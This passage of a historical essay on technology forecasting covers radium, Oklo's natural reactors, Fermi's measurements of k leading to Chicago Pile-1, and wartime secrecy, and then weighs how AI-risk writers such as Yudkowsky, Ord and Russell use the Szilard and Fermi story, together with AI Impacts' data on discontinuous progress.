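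Proposed energy sources had a mixed record, and radium was the most recent disappointment. Badash and colleagues quote an American chemist who wondered in 1900 whether bicycles would soon carry radium lanterns. After Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radium stays warmer than its surroundings, newspapers claimed that an ounce of it could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world. The chemist William Ramsay warned in 1911 that radium was too scarce to justify high hopes. It ended up being used in watch dials and cancer treatment.

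The base rate for this class depends heavily on who is counting, because nobody kept a list of failed proposals. The history of energy could even support optimism. The historian Henry Adams, whose autobiography appeared in 1918, plotted the supply of energy since the Middle Ages and found that it was growing ever faster, with radium bending the curve further upward. A forecaster who extended his curve would have expected a great new source of energy, even though counting proposals would have given reason to doubt any particular candidate.

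### An expert in explosives

Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, judged the atomic bomb by what he knew of explosives. He had specialised in gunnery and once headed the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Sometime between Truman taking office in April 1945 and the first test that July, Leahy reportedly told him, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

Truman is the only source for these words, which he published in his memoirs ten years later. Leahy himself admitted to a similar but milder mistake. He said he had discounted the bomb's effectiveness, not that he had expected it to fail to go off, and he attributed the error to his "long experience with explosives in the Navy". His admission appears on the quotations website Quotewise, which gives no source but probably took it from his 1950 memoir.

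Writers also disagree about how long Leahy's doubts lasted. *As Leahy Saw It*, Neumann's review of the memoir, notes that Leahy still doubted the bomb's killing power even after the news from Hiroshima. In *Atomic Bomb Quote from an Admiral*, an internet forum discussion, one contributor says Leahy bet King George VI in early August that the bomb would fail. Another, who had worked through Leahy's papers, believes that such stories are postwar inventions and that his objections after the July test were moral. The exact quotation may therefore be inaccurate. It is fairly safe to say that Leahy relied on his knowledge of explosives and that it misled him, since he had no reason to invent the mistake.

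Leahy's experience misled him because chemical explosives have no critical mass. Their explosions grow with the size of the charge, so a gunnery officer can test a small sample and scale up the result. A piece of uranium-235 below the critical mass does not explode. Leahy also had less excuse than the forecasters of 1935, because the Chicago reactor had shown more than two years before he spoke that a chain reaction was possible.

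### All matter on Earth

The largest reference class was everything on the planet. Badash and colleagues recount that Rutherford told his friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, not to worry about atomic disintegration, because a planet this old would already have suffered any disaster it could cause. The argument assumes that nature has had ample time and material to start a runaway reaction, and that such a reaction would have destroyed the Earth or at least left obvious traces. If both assumptions hold, the Earth's survival means that the reaction is impossible.

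Frisch used the same argument in early 1939. In his memoir, *What Little I Remember*, he described how the Danish physicist Christian Møller suggested that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus might release neutrons, which could start a chain reaction. Frisch answered that uranium deposits would then have blown up long ago. He soon realised that this was naive, because ores contain other elements that absorb neutrons, and a seam may be so thin that most of the neutrons escape.

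Frisch had seen why a deposit might fail to react even if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, but he did not know that some deposits had reacted. In June 1972, staff at a French enrichment plant found slightly too little uranium-235 in a sample. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (Davis, Gould and Sharapov, 2014) recounts how investigators traced the sample to the Oklo mine in Gabon, where the uranium in some of the ore was 0.600 percent uranium-235 instead of the normal 0.7202 percent. The missing uranium-235 had undergone fission about two billion years ago.

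The Oklo ore still contained the products of fission. Neodymium-142, an isotope that fission does not produce, makes up 27 percent of ordinary neodymium but only 1.4 percent of the neodymium in one Oklo sample. The proportions of the other neodymium isotopes in the ore closely matched those produced by fission after researchers corrected for natural neodymium and later changes.

Geologists have since counted 15 to 17 separate reactor zones, all but one in the Oklo area. *Fundamental constants* (2024) gives their power as 10 to 50 kilowatts. The upper figure is about the power of a small car engine. One well-studied zone consumed 1,800 kilograms of uranium-235 over 850,000 years, about two grams a year.

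Water regulated these reactors and kept them from blowing up. Groundwater slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. As the reaction heated the ore, the water turned to steam and the reaction stopped. It started again when the ore had cooled and water had seeped back in. Researchers worked out from xenon trapped in the minerals of one zone that the reactor ran for half an hour at a time and then shut down for two and a half hours.

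Both of Rutherford's assumptions therefore fail for chain reactions. Several had occurred naturally, but their traces were so faint that nobody noticed them until the nuclear industry began measuring uranium isotopes precisely.

### Two billion years of failed trials

Natural reactors stopped being possible because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238. Uranium-235 made up about 4.0 percent of natural uranium 2.1 billion years ago, and 2.3 percent by 1.4 billion years ago. According to Davis and colleagues, the Oklo reactors needed concentrated uranium with at least 3 percent uranium-235, plenty of water, and almost no neutron-absorbing elements.

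The effect on the multiplication factor k is large. According to *Neutron Moderation in the Oklo Natural Reactor*, a uniform mixture of water and natural uranium can reach a k of at most 0.838 today. Two billion years ago the same mixture could have reached about 1.3.

Still earlier, natural uranium was even richer in uranium-235, but there was no rich ore. About 2.2 billion years ago, bacteria raised the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere roughly a hundredfold. Uranium could then dissolve in water, which carried it to places where it settled in concentrated deposits. Natural reactors like those at Oklo were possible for perhaps half a billion years, between the arrival of rich ore and the decline of uranium-235. Rutherford counted the whole age of the planet as evidence, but for most of that time no natural reactor could have run.

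The argument is much stronger against a different fear, that a wave of disintegration could spread through all matter. Rutherford had joked about this in 1903, and Smithells may have worried about something similar. Ordinary rock, air and water do not sustain such a reaction, and billions of years of lightning, volcanoes and meteorites are good evidence of that. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record it if the Earth had burned up. That objection doesn't apply to the Moon and the other planets, which have also survived.

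Reasoning from nature's record is strongest when natural events have already been more extreme than the planned experiment. Physicists used it in 2008 to answer fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays had been striking the planet for billions of years, some with more energy than the accelerator could produce. The builders of the Chicago reactor, by contrast, created conditions not found in nature. No uranium deposit is embedded in highly purified graphite, and none consists of nearly pure uranium-235.

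In 1940, Scientific American made the same mistake with laboratory evidence. *Don't Worry*, an essay by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, discusses the magazine's article, which reassured readers about chain reactions. French physicists had tested a large mass of uranium under water and found that the chain died out. They cautioned that this might be true only of their experiment, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general. The French result was right for natural uranium and water, as the limit of 0.838 confirms, but the Chicago group used graphite instead of water, and its reactor ran in 1942.

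Sandberg argues that evidence from known conditions can rule something out only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly beyond them. The impossibility must also be relevant to the danger. Even if AI systems will always make things up, he says, that doesn't make them safe, because people make things up too and can be very dangerous. Physicists could change the conditions for a chain reaction, and the result did not extend smoothly beyond the known ones, because k could pass 1.

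### Why a run of failures says so little

A chain reaction cannot sustain itself at a k of 0.2 or 0.99. A forecaster who records only whether each attempt succeeded will count both as failures, and so cannot tell whether the next attempt is close to the threshold.

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of success from such a record, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance after n failures and no successes. Suppose a team builds twenty reactors, raising k by 0.02 each time, from 0.61 in the first to 0.99 in the last, and all of them fail. Laplace's rule gives a one in three chance of success after the first failure and one in 22, or less than 5 percent, after the twentieth. The next reactor has a k of 1.01 and sustains a chain reaction. The estimate falls as k approaches the threshold and is lowest just before the team succeeds.

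The rule treats every attempt as having the same unknown chance of success, so the order of the results doesn't matter. This is reasonable for late trains, but in the example, the quantity that decides the outcome rises from one attempt to the next. The base rate would also mislead after the success, because only one reactor in 21 has worked, but a copy of the last one would almost certainly work too.

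Failures can still be informative about a threshold. If k stays the same, one failure shows that an identical reactor will also fail. If k varies at random, as it might among present-day ore deposits, a long run of failures shows that k is rarely near 1, and the base rate is a fair guide to the next deposit. Past failures are a poor guide when k is moving toward the threshold, or when the next case's k is unknown and may be very different from the earlier ones.

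Physicists in the 1930s were in the second situation, because they were trying many different reactions rather than improving one step by step. Nearly all of these reactions had a k of practically zero, but it turned out that k could exceed 1 in uranium. They would have learned almost nothing about uranium from hundreds more failures with light elements.

The search for natural reactors shows how much more informative an estimate of k can be than a count of failures. In 1953 George Wetherill and Mark Inghram studied xenon in uranium ore from the Congo and found that neutrons had caused some of the fissions in it. They judged the deposit "twenty-five percent of the way to becoming a pile", meaning a reactor, and remarked that two billion years earlier it would have been close to running, whereas in a count it would only have been one more failure.

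The Soviet physicist Yakov Zeldovich had apparently seen the same possibility in 1941. *Natural Nuclear Reactor Oklo and Variation of Fundamental Constants Part 1* includes a colleague's recollection that Zeldovich said a chain reaction would have been easier a billion years ago, but did not mention natural reactors.

In 1956 the chemist Paul Kuroda applied Fermi's reactor theory to a uranium ore from Saxony. He found that k could have been above 1 in the distant past, given the right amount of water and a deposit more than a few feet thick. He then examined ores from several places and found no sign of a chain reaction. *Teaching About Nature's Nuclear Reactors* relays Kuroda's account that the idea was so unpopular he could publish it only because one journal accepted short papers without peer review. No natural reactor was found until 1972.

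Kuroda's failed search was evidence about the ores he tested, but only weak evidence about all the others. Anyone who dismissed the idea of a natural reactor because nobody had found one was giving that search too much weight, although Kuroda's calculation did not prove that one had existed.

### When "this case is different" is a good reason

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among classes the reference class problem. In 1939, bombarding uranium with neutrons could be classed as an induced nuclear reaction, a proposed source of energy or a possible explosive, and each class suggested a different forecast. The usual advice is to choose the narrowest class that still has enough cases, but too few cases closely resembled uranium for that to help.

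Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects both theories that define probability as a frequency and versions of the other main theories, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. His answer is that a probability is always relative to some condition, so it is a mistake to look for the one true probability of an event. He conceded that this leaves open which of the many conditional probabilities a person should act on, which is the question a forecaster has to answer.

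If forecasters could drop a reference class whenever a case seemed special, the class would not limit their forecasts, because every case seems special to the people working on it. Kahneman's colleagues could have said that their team was unusually capable, and radium enthusiasts could point to a real and enormous store of energy. Szilard thought he had found an exception in beryllium and later suspected one in indium, and he was wrong both times.

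A difference between a new case and earlier failures is a good reason to leave their reference class only if it removes the cause of those failures. A more powerful accelerator still needed new projectiles for every nucleus it split, and evidence that atoms contained a great deal of energy did not change that. A reaction that released its own neutrons would remove the need, as Szilard and Landau had both recognised by the end of 1934.

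Someone must also have observed the difference. Szilard had only inferred from a faulty table of masses that beryllium would release energy, whereas in March 1939 he and Zinn counted neutrons coming out of uranium. It helps if the forecaster has said in advance which observation would be decisive, because failing to find it then counts against the idea. Szilard did this in 1934 when he proposed testing every element for neutrons.

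By this standard, a forecaster in 1935 was right to give atomic energy a low probability, but should have kept it above zero and written down what would raise it. The discovery of fission was a reason to reconsider, since a split uranium nucleus was likely to release neutrons. The neutron counts of March and April 1939 were a reason to stop using earlier reactions as the reference class. Physicists knew of no other reaction in which a slow neutron released two or more new ones, so there was no new base rate to use instead. The counts also left open whether k could exceed 1.

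## How measurement made the threshold predictable, 1939 to 1942

Physicists measured k to find out whether it could exceed 1. Fermi, who in February 1939 had put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent, led most of this work, first at Columbia and from the spring of 1942 in Chicago. By the end of November 1942, his group could predict which layer of a growing pile would take it over the threshold.

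### Measuring k in a pile too small to run

By February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had separately concluded that a pile would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. Weart lists this among the discoveries that nobody published at the time. It was still unclear whether any material was good enough. According to Smyth's official history, which Atomic Archive reproduces, Pegram reported in August 1940 that the latest experiments had not settled whether a chain reaction was possible, but that the signs were better than before.

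By the end of 1941 physicists understood the theory of such a pile almost completely but were still unsure of some of the numbers that went into it. Smyth wrote that the whole project depended on whether anyone could raise k above 1 in a practical system.

For most of 1942 the group didn't have enough material to build a full-size pile and see whether it ran, so they used a method Fermi had already invented for testing a smaller one. The experimenters put a source of neutrons near the bottom and counted the neutrons at different heights. The count always fell with distance from the source, partly because neutrons escaped through the sides. If it fell more slowly than it would from escape alone, fission was adding more neutrons than the materials absorbed, and a large enough pile would sustain a chain reaction.

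The values of k from these test piles therefore describe an imaginary pile of infinite size, from which no neutrons escape. A real pile made in the same way has a lower k, which rises as the pile grows. The test piles were safe because their small size kept their actual k well below 1, even if the k calculated for an infinite pile was above 1.

### The sequence of values

The values below come from Smyth's history and from *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of about 90 piles that physicists in six countries built by the end of 1946.

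| Date | k, calculated for infinite size |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | 0.87 |
| March to April 1942 | 0.918 |
| May 1942 | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | 1.007 |
| Late summer 1942 | 1.014 |
| October 1942 | 1.035 |
| November 1942 | 1.039 |

Fermi's group built 29 of these piles, and none sustained a chain reaction or produced useful energy. A forecaster who counted each one as a failed attempt and applied Laplace's rule would have given the next pile about one chance in 31 of working. But the group knew by July that a large enough pile should work.

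Smyth recalled that everyone expected to improve on the first value, 0.87, but nobody could be certain of reaching 1. Anderson, who helped make the measurement, thought the prospects "fairly promising" because the group could already think of enough improvements. The experimenters had traced part of the shortfall to two specific faults, and they believed each was lowering the value by a few percent. They knew how much the value had to rise and roughly how much some of the improvements would raise it.

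On 1 July 1942, Arthur Compton, who by then directed the Chicago laboratory, used this kind of reasoning to predict that purer materials could bring k to between 1.04 and 1.05. No test pile had yet passed the threshold of 1. One reached 1.007 later that month, and the best test pile of the type he had in mind eventually reached about 1.04, so he had predicted roughly how far past the threshold the group could get.

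Compton also forecast dates. In December 1941, when the best measured value of k was still 0.87, he proposed to achieve a chain reaction by 1 October 1942 and to have a pilot plant for plutonium running a year after that. The chain reaction came two months late and the pilot plant about five weeks late. These dates were partly plans, which Compton had the authority and soon the money to carry out, so they are weaker evidence of his foresight than his forecast of k. Knowing k was also not enough to predict a date, because the date depended on the supply of material. Anderson recalled that planning for the full-size pile began in early July, when it became clear that enough material would arrive by November.

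### The prediction for Chicago Pile-1

The group began assembling the pile, later called Chicago Pile-1, on 16 November. From the fifteenth layer on, they counted neutrons at a fixed point at the end of each shift. The count rises without limit as a pile approaches the threshold, which makes it hard to extrapolate. Fermi therefore plotted a ratio that would fall to zero at the threshold, and extended the line to predict which layer would bring the ratio to zero.

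By late November the line pointed to the 56th layer, according to Reed, and Fermi decided to add a 57th. Anderson's shift finished that layer on the night of 1 December. His count showed that the pile would start if he removed the last control rod. He was tempted to be the first to make a pile run, but Fermi had foreseen this and made him promise to lock the rods in place and go to bed.

The next day Fermi had the physicist George Weil pull out the last rod in stages. Before each stage Fermi used a slide rule to work out how far the neutron count would rise. *Assembly for the Test*, an account on the Atomic Archive website, describes him pointing to a spot on the chart and saying, "The trace will go to this point and level off." It levelled off there a few minutes later. He used each reading to improve the next prediction. The Nuclear Museum recounts that in the afternoon he told Compton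 the next stage would make the reaction self-sustaining. At 3:36 p.m. the count rose without levelling off.

The forecast from the test piles had been less accurate. According to Smyth's appendix on the pile, also at Atomic Archive, the pile reached critical size at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The test piles had evidently given values of k that were a little too low. Reaching the threshold early was good news for the project, but the builders had not expected it. They were safe because they had kept control strips in the pile from the start and checked its progress every day.

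### Why this threshold could be forecast

Fermi's group knew from an accepted theory where the threshold was before anyone had crossed it. Without the theory, they could have measured a rise in k from 0.87 to 0.98 and still not known whether anything would happen at 1. The theory also implied that results from a small pile would hold for a large one, and the group checked this by building piles of the same design in different sizes. Reed's survey includes what may be one such comparison, in which k was 1.014 for one pile and 1.012 for the next, which had about twice the volume.

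The builders also had a single number, k, that summed up the state of the system. Changing the purity of the materials or the layout of the pile raised or lowered k, so they could compare different kinds of improvements and see whether together they would be enough to sustain a chain reaction.

Finally, they could measure that number while it was safely below the threshold. Szilard had understood in 1934 that a chain reaction would have a threshold, but he had no suitable material for measuring how close it was. Fermi knew more in 1939, but he could offer only a rough probability because nobody had made the measurements.

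These conditions helped only with forecasts that could be based on k. In November 1941 Compton's committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that bombs might be available within three or four years, and the United States bombed Hiroshima about three years and nine months later. But the committee had no measurement of the industrial task comparable to k, and the same report put the cost at roughly $80 million to $130 million. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

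The method also didn't protect against bad measurements. German physicists had much the same theory and built about 20 piles, but in January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. The Germans turned to a much scarcer material and never achieved a chain reaction. Fermi and Anderson had measured carbon's absorption correctly in the spring of 1940, but the Germans didn't know this because Pegram had persuaded Fermi not to publish the result.

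### Secrecy after 1940

Szilard tried in 1939 to stop physicists from publishing their work on fission, but the French went ahead. Physicists in Britain, France and Germany began to withhold their work after war broke out that September, but American journals kept printing papers on fission. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, which concluded that a reactor had a strong chance of working. He then persuaded Anderson to withhold his doctoral thesis. Pegram deposited $75 with Columbia's library to guarantee the thesis would eventually be published, so that Anderson could still receive his degree.

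According to Weart, the last gap in secrecy closed after 15 June 1940, when the Physical Review published a discovery by two Berkeley physicists who had not realised that it bore on making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject. The physicists did this voluntarily, and no government official took part.

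After that, an outsider could still read that fission released more than one neutron and that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. Fermi had known roughly this much in 1939, and it supported little more than a rough guess like his. By the summer of 1942 an insider knew that k had risen from 0.87 to above 1 in less than a year. An insider and an outsider of equal ability could therefore reasonably give very different forecasts.

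The government was already acting on what the insiders knew. *Computations Forecast Success*, another account on the Atomic Archive, notes that officials were negotiating with DuPont over a plutonium plant, eventually worth $350 million, before the pile it depended on had run. Few of the people building the pile knew how much money was at stake.

Some of the people most exposed to the experiment knew nothing about it. Compton let Fermi build the pile in the middle of Chicago after hearing Fermi's analysis of the risks. He did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, because Hutchins could not judge the danger himself and would have had to refuse, which Compton believed would have been wrong. The experiment went safely, but secrecy had left the decision to a man who was responsible for the project's success, and the university, which would bear some of the risk, provided no independent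 check.

### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and American physicists did not respond. By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short article on his life, recounts that he noticed recent foreign journals no longer carried papers on nuclear subjects. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on atomic weapons. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet bomb project, and then to Stalin when Kurchatov did not reply.

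Flerov was right, but the silence was weaker evidence than the story suggests. American papers disappeared in the summer of 1940, about a year and a half before the United States committed to an all-out effort. The government's budget for uranium research that summer was $140,000. At first, the silence showed only that physicists thought the subject might be dangerous. Someone who had drawn Flerov's conclusion in 1940 would have imagined a far larger American project than existed. The missing papers also did not reveal the value of k, so Flerov could not tell how close the Americans were.

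Moscow had received warnings before Flerov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Until then, Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, listed "the complete lack of any American response" to the 1940 discovery as one of several things that convinced the Soviets. His statement comes from a book by the American physicist Herbert York, as quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books. Flerov's inference probably strengthened a case that spies had already made.

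### How surprised outsiders were in 1945

Newspapers and magazines openly discussed the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, and Badash and colleagues call it "common knowledge" at the time. Most nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build one, if anybody did. In August 1945, people who remembered those discussions had more reason to be surprised by how soon the bomb came than by the bomb itself. Others may have forgotten the discussions or never read them, and press coverage from 1939 is only indirect evidence of how people felt six years later.

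The German physicists at Farm Hall were among the best-informed outsiders in the world, yet Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of the Hiroshima bomb. They had seen no American results since 1940, and their own piles had never reached the threshold, so it was natural to assume that the Americans had met the same difficulties. Nothing in the open literature could have corrected them.

Stalin was much less of an outsider, because his spies had told him about the project. Yet *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as attaching relatively little importance to atomic bombs in a full-scale war. Admiral Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, was even closer to the project and also underestimated the bomb. Stalin and Leahy both already knew about the project, so publishing the values of k would probably have helped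 Heisenberg more, because he would have understood at once what they meant.

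## How much one famous episode proves

Writers who worry about AI have told the story of Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi for more than a decade, usually to warn readers against trusting experts who call a technology impossible or remote. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used it in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), one of several replies on Edge.org to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Another contributor, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had suggested a timescale of centuries. Russell answered that someone can see how to do something within hours of an authority declaring it impossible. He added that this did not prove AI would be the end of the world.

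Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a broader conclusion in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thinks that people in groups are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, because every warning sign will be open to argument. As historical evidence, he says that five years before a breakthrough, even the scientists closest to it very often think it is decades away, and his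 examples include Fermi and Wilbur Wright.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more modest claim in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In a passage quoted in *Failures in technology forecasting*, he accepts that people should doubt a technology when leading scientists firmly dismiss it, but he thinks such scientists have been wrong too often for anyone to stake their life on their judgment.

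Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the story in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that a person can sometimes see that a technology is possible before everyone else does, and that first intuitions, even a leading expert's, are a poor guide to drastic change. They reject the idea that a remote possibility is worth worrying about just because it might kill us.

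### Checking the retellings

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe were more exact in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), writing that Szilard invented the neutron chain reaction "less than 24 hours" after Rutherford spoke. They added that detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed a few years later. Ord writes in his main text that Szilard discovered the idea "the very next morning", though he mentions the debate over the date in a footnote. The date is uncertain, and the earliest firm evidence is Szilard's patent application of March 1934.

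Whether it took him hours or weeks, Szilard had an idea in 1933 but no material to make it work. The discovery of fission was more than five years away and the Chicago reactor more than nine. Anyone who had told Rutherford's audience that atomic power was at least nine years off would have been right. Russell's example shows how quickly someone can find a flaw in an expert's argument, but not how soon anyone can build the technology.

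In his essay, Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford dismissed energy from "atomic fission", which nobody knew about in 1933. This error makes it look as if Rutherford had considered and rejected the process that later worked. Yudkowsky's main point about him is better supported. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers who call general intelligence distant are reporting how hard it would be to build with their present tools, and Rutherford was likewise judging the methods of 1933.

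Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent in about the beginning of February 1939, three years and ten months before the Chicago reactor ran. Yudkowsky gives the gap as three years. Ord gives it as four, which is closer, and 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* repeats his figure. Yudkowsky also reports that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is right, but the wording presents a stated chance of success as a statement of disbelief. Yudkowsky believes Fermi said a year later that useful power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but he admits he has no citation.

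The online supplement departs furthest from the historical record. It goes straight from Szilard's street crossing in 1933 to his argument with Fermi, and calls Hitler Germany's "new chancellor", although he had held the office for six years by then. It leaves out Szilard's failed search for a suitable element, his letter withdrawing the patent, and the discovery of fission. These omissions make it seem that Szilard knew all along that a chain reaction was possible, when he knew only that one would be possible if such an element existed.

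Yudkowsky and Soares also write that Fermi remained a sceptic almost until he oversaw the first reactor. But by July 1942, five months before the reactor ran, his group had measured a k above 1 for a large enough pile. Yudkowsky was more accurate in his 2017 essay, where he wrote that Fermi could see how to build the pile three months before he did.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument Fermi could have had for his doubts. He had a reasonable one, because nobody had yet shown that fission released neutrons. In a footnote, they reply to people who suggest, in Fermi's defence, that he had the Earth's survival in mind. They say that Fermi was wrong, so such defences only show that one can always find plausible arguments against something true. Here they are judging his reasoning by how things turned out.

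### Aird's objections and the replies

Michael Aird wrote *Failures in technology forecasting* in 2020, while working with the research group Convergence Analysis. He largely agreed with Ord and Yudkowsky about AI and objected only to their evidence. They relied on the same few cases: Rutherford, Fermi, the Wright brothers and, in Yudkowsky's essay, nuclear engineering in general. Aird thought each case was less clear than it looked.

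The Wright case rests on a 1908 speech in which Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Aird points out in his essay that Wilbur may have embellished the memory, or may have made the original remark out of frustration. Even if he meant it, a single private remark is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish.

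Aird found Rutherford's error less surprising because Rutherford's dismissal had provoked Szilard into proving him wrong. A commenter replied that this made matters worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that effect, and so the episode shows how unpredictable technology is. The commenter added that if confident dismissals regularly backfired, the greatest dangers would be the ones experts had ruled out. Aird largely conceded the point. But the provocation probably had little effect on when atomic energy arrived, because Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission without Szilard's help.

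In discussing Fermi, the commenter who thought that a badly worded ten percent misleads as much as a wrong forecast also gave an example from AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the commenter argued that the debate would look very different if everyone knew that such phrases meant ten percent. Aird replied that listeners can ask for a number. Rabi did so in 1939 and got one immediately, so asking is easy when the expert is willing to answer. That doesn't help as much when people only read the expert's remark in a newspaper.

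Aird noted that the military had kept its work on nuclear engineering secret, whereas AI research in 2020 was mostly open. Outsiders might therefore be less surprised by AI than they were by the atomic bomb. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of historical jumps in technology, replied that what matters is how open the research is when the dramatic advances begin. He expected it to be closed by then, so only insiders would have advance warning unless progress was slow enough for outsiders to extrapolate.

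One reader objected to the whole exercise because people can always find some reason not to count a failed prediction as serious. This warning is fair, since most forecasts have some flaw in their wording, source or circumstances, and a critic who excused every failure on those grounds would conclude that experts never make mistakes.

### What hand-picked failures can show

Aird's most important objection is that somebody chose these cases because the forecasts had failed. This objection applies even if Ord and Yudkowsky describe all the cases accurately.

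Two hypothetical archives each contain 1,000 expert forecasts that some technology will not arrive soon. Ten of the forecasts in the first archive turned out wrong, and 500 in the second. A writer who wants four striking failures can find them in either archive, so a reader who sees only those four cannot tell which archive they came from. Four failures would be very informative if the writer had drawn four forecasts at random, because all four would be wrong about one time in 16 with the second archive and about one time in 200 million with the first.

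A commenter defended small samples with an example from a book on measurement, in which someone who has no idea what a gram is learns a great deal by weighing a single jelly baby. That is true of a jelly baby taken at random from the packet, but the historical cases were hand-picked. Kokotajlo argued more convincingly that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small set. If history contains only 100 important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least two percent of important advances have done so. He admitted that he had no principled way to draw up the list. The atomic bomb is also only a partial example, because newspapers had openly discussed such a weapon in 1939 and people were surprised mainly by the timing.

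Ord's conclusion can still hold despite all this, because a few real failures are enough to show that experts are fallible, and if a mistake could kill everyone, even a one percent failure rate is too high to rely on them. Yudkowsky claims that experts are "very often" this wrong, but a handful of chosen failures cannot show how often experts fail.

### Counting jumps instead of telling stories

Kokotajlo suggested that a study by his colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, might provide a less biased sample. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) was meant to measure how often technologies improve abruptly, as a starting point for expectations about AI. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

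The researchers express the size of a jump in years. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, some measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. It now stands at 800. At the old rate, that rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers call a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if they judge it a clear break from the earlier trend.

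Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in the study. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT equal one kilogram of each. This figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. Grace (2015), an early post, described this as fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years followed by more than eleven at once. Eleven doublings at the old pace would have taken at least 6,000 years. The full study puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and other reasonable ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

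The jump disappears when the measure is cost. The figures below are AI Impacts' estimates of the cost of producing the explosive energy of one ton of TNT, with older prices converted to 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
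| Planned US nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

These numbers are rough. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot, before the flight to Nagasaki, whether he knew the price of his bomb, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, so complete conventional bombs cost more than the amounts in the table. AI Impacts concludes only that nuclear weapons brought no clear gain in cost-effectiveness at first.

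The amount a single aircraft could destroy jumped enormously in 1945, but the amount destroyed per dollar may not have jumped at all. A forecast that AI will or won't "jump" is similarly incomplete until the forecaster says which measure they mean.

### How rare the large jumps were

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that ten events had caused large, robust jumps. Of the 38 trends it examined, 12 (32 percent) contained at least one such jump. The average rate was about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or roughly a one in 100 chance per decade for a particular trend.

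AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its sample is biased too. But it also counted the trends without jumps, and the direction of the bias is known, so the researchers could treat the rate as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The cases that Ord and Yudkowsky used provide no such bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 with big discontinuities. Its author guessed that about a third of these would count as large and robust after a closer look, which would be four in 50, or 8 percent, and suspected that even this was too high. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because AI Impacts counted trends and the survey counted technologies, but AI Impacts' selection would be expected to produce the higher rate.

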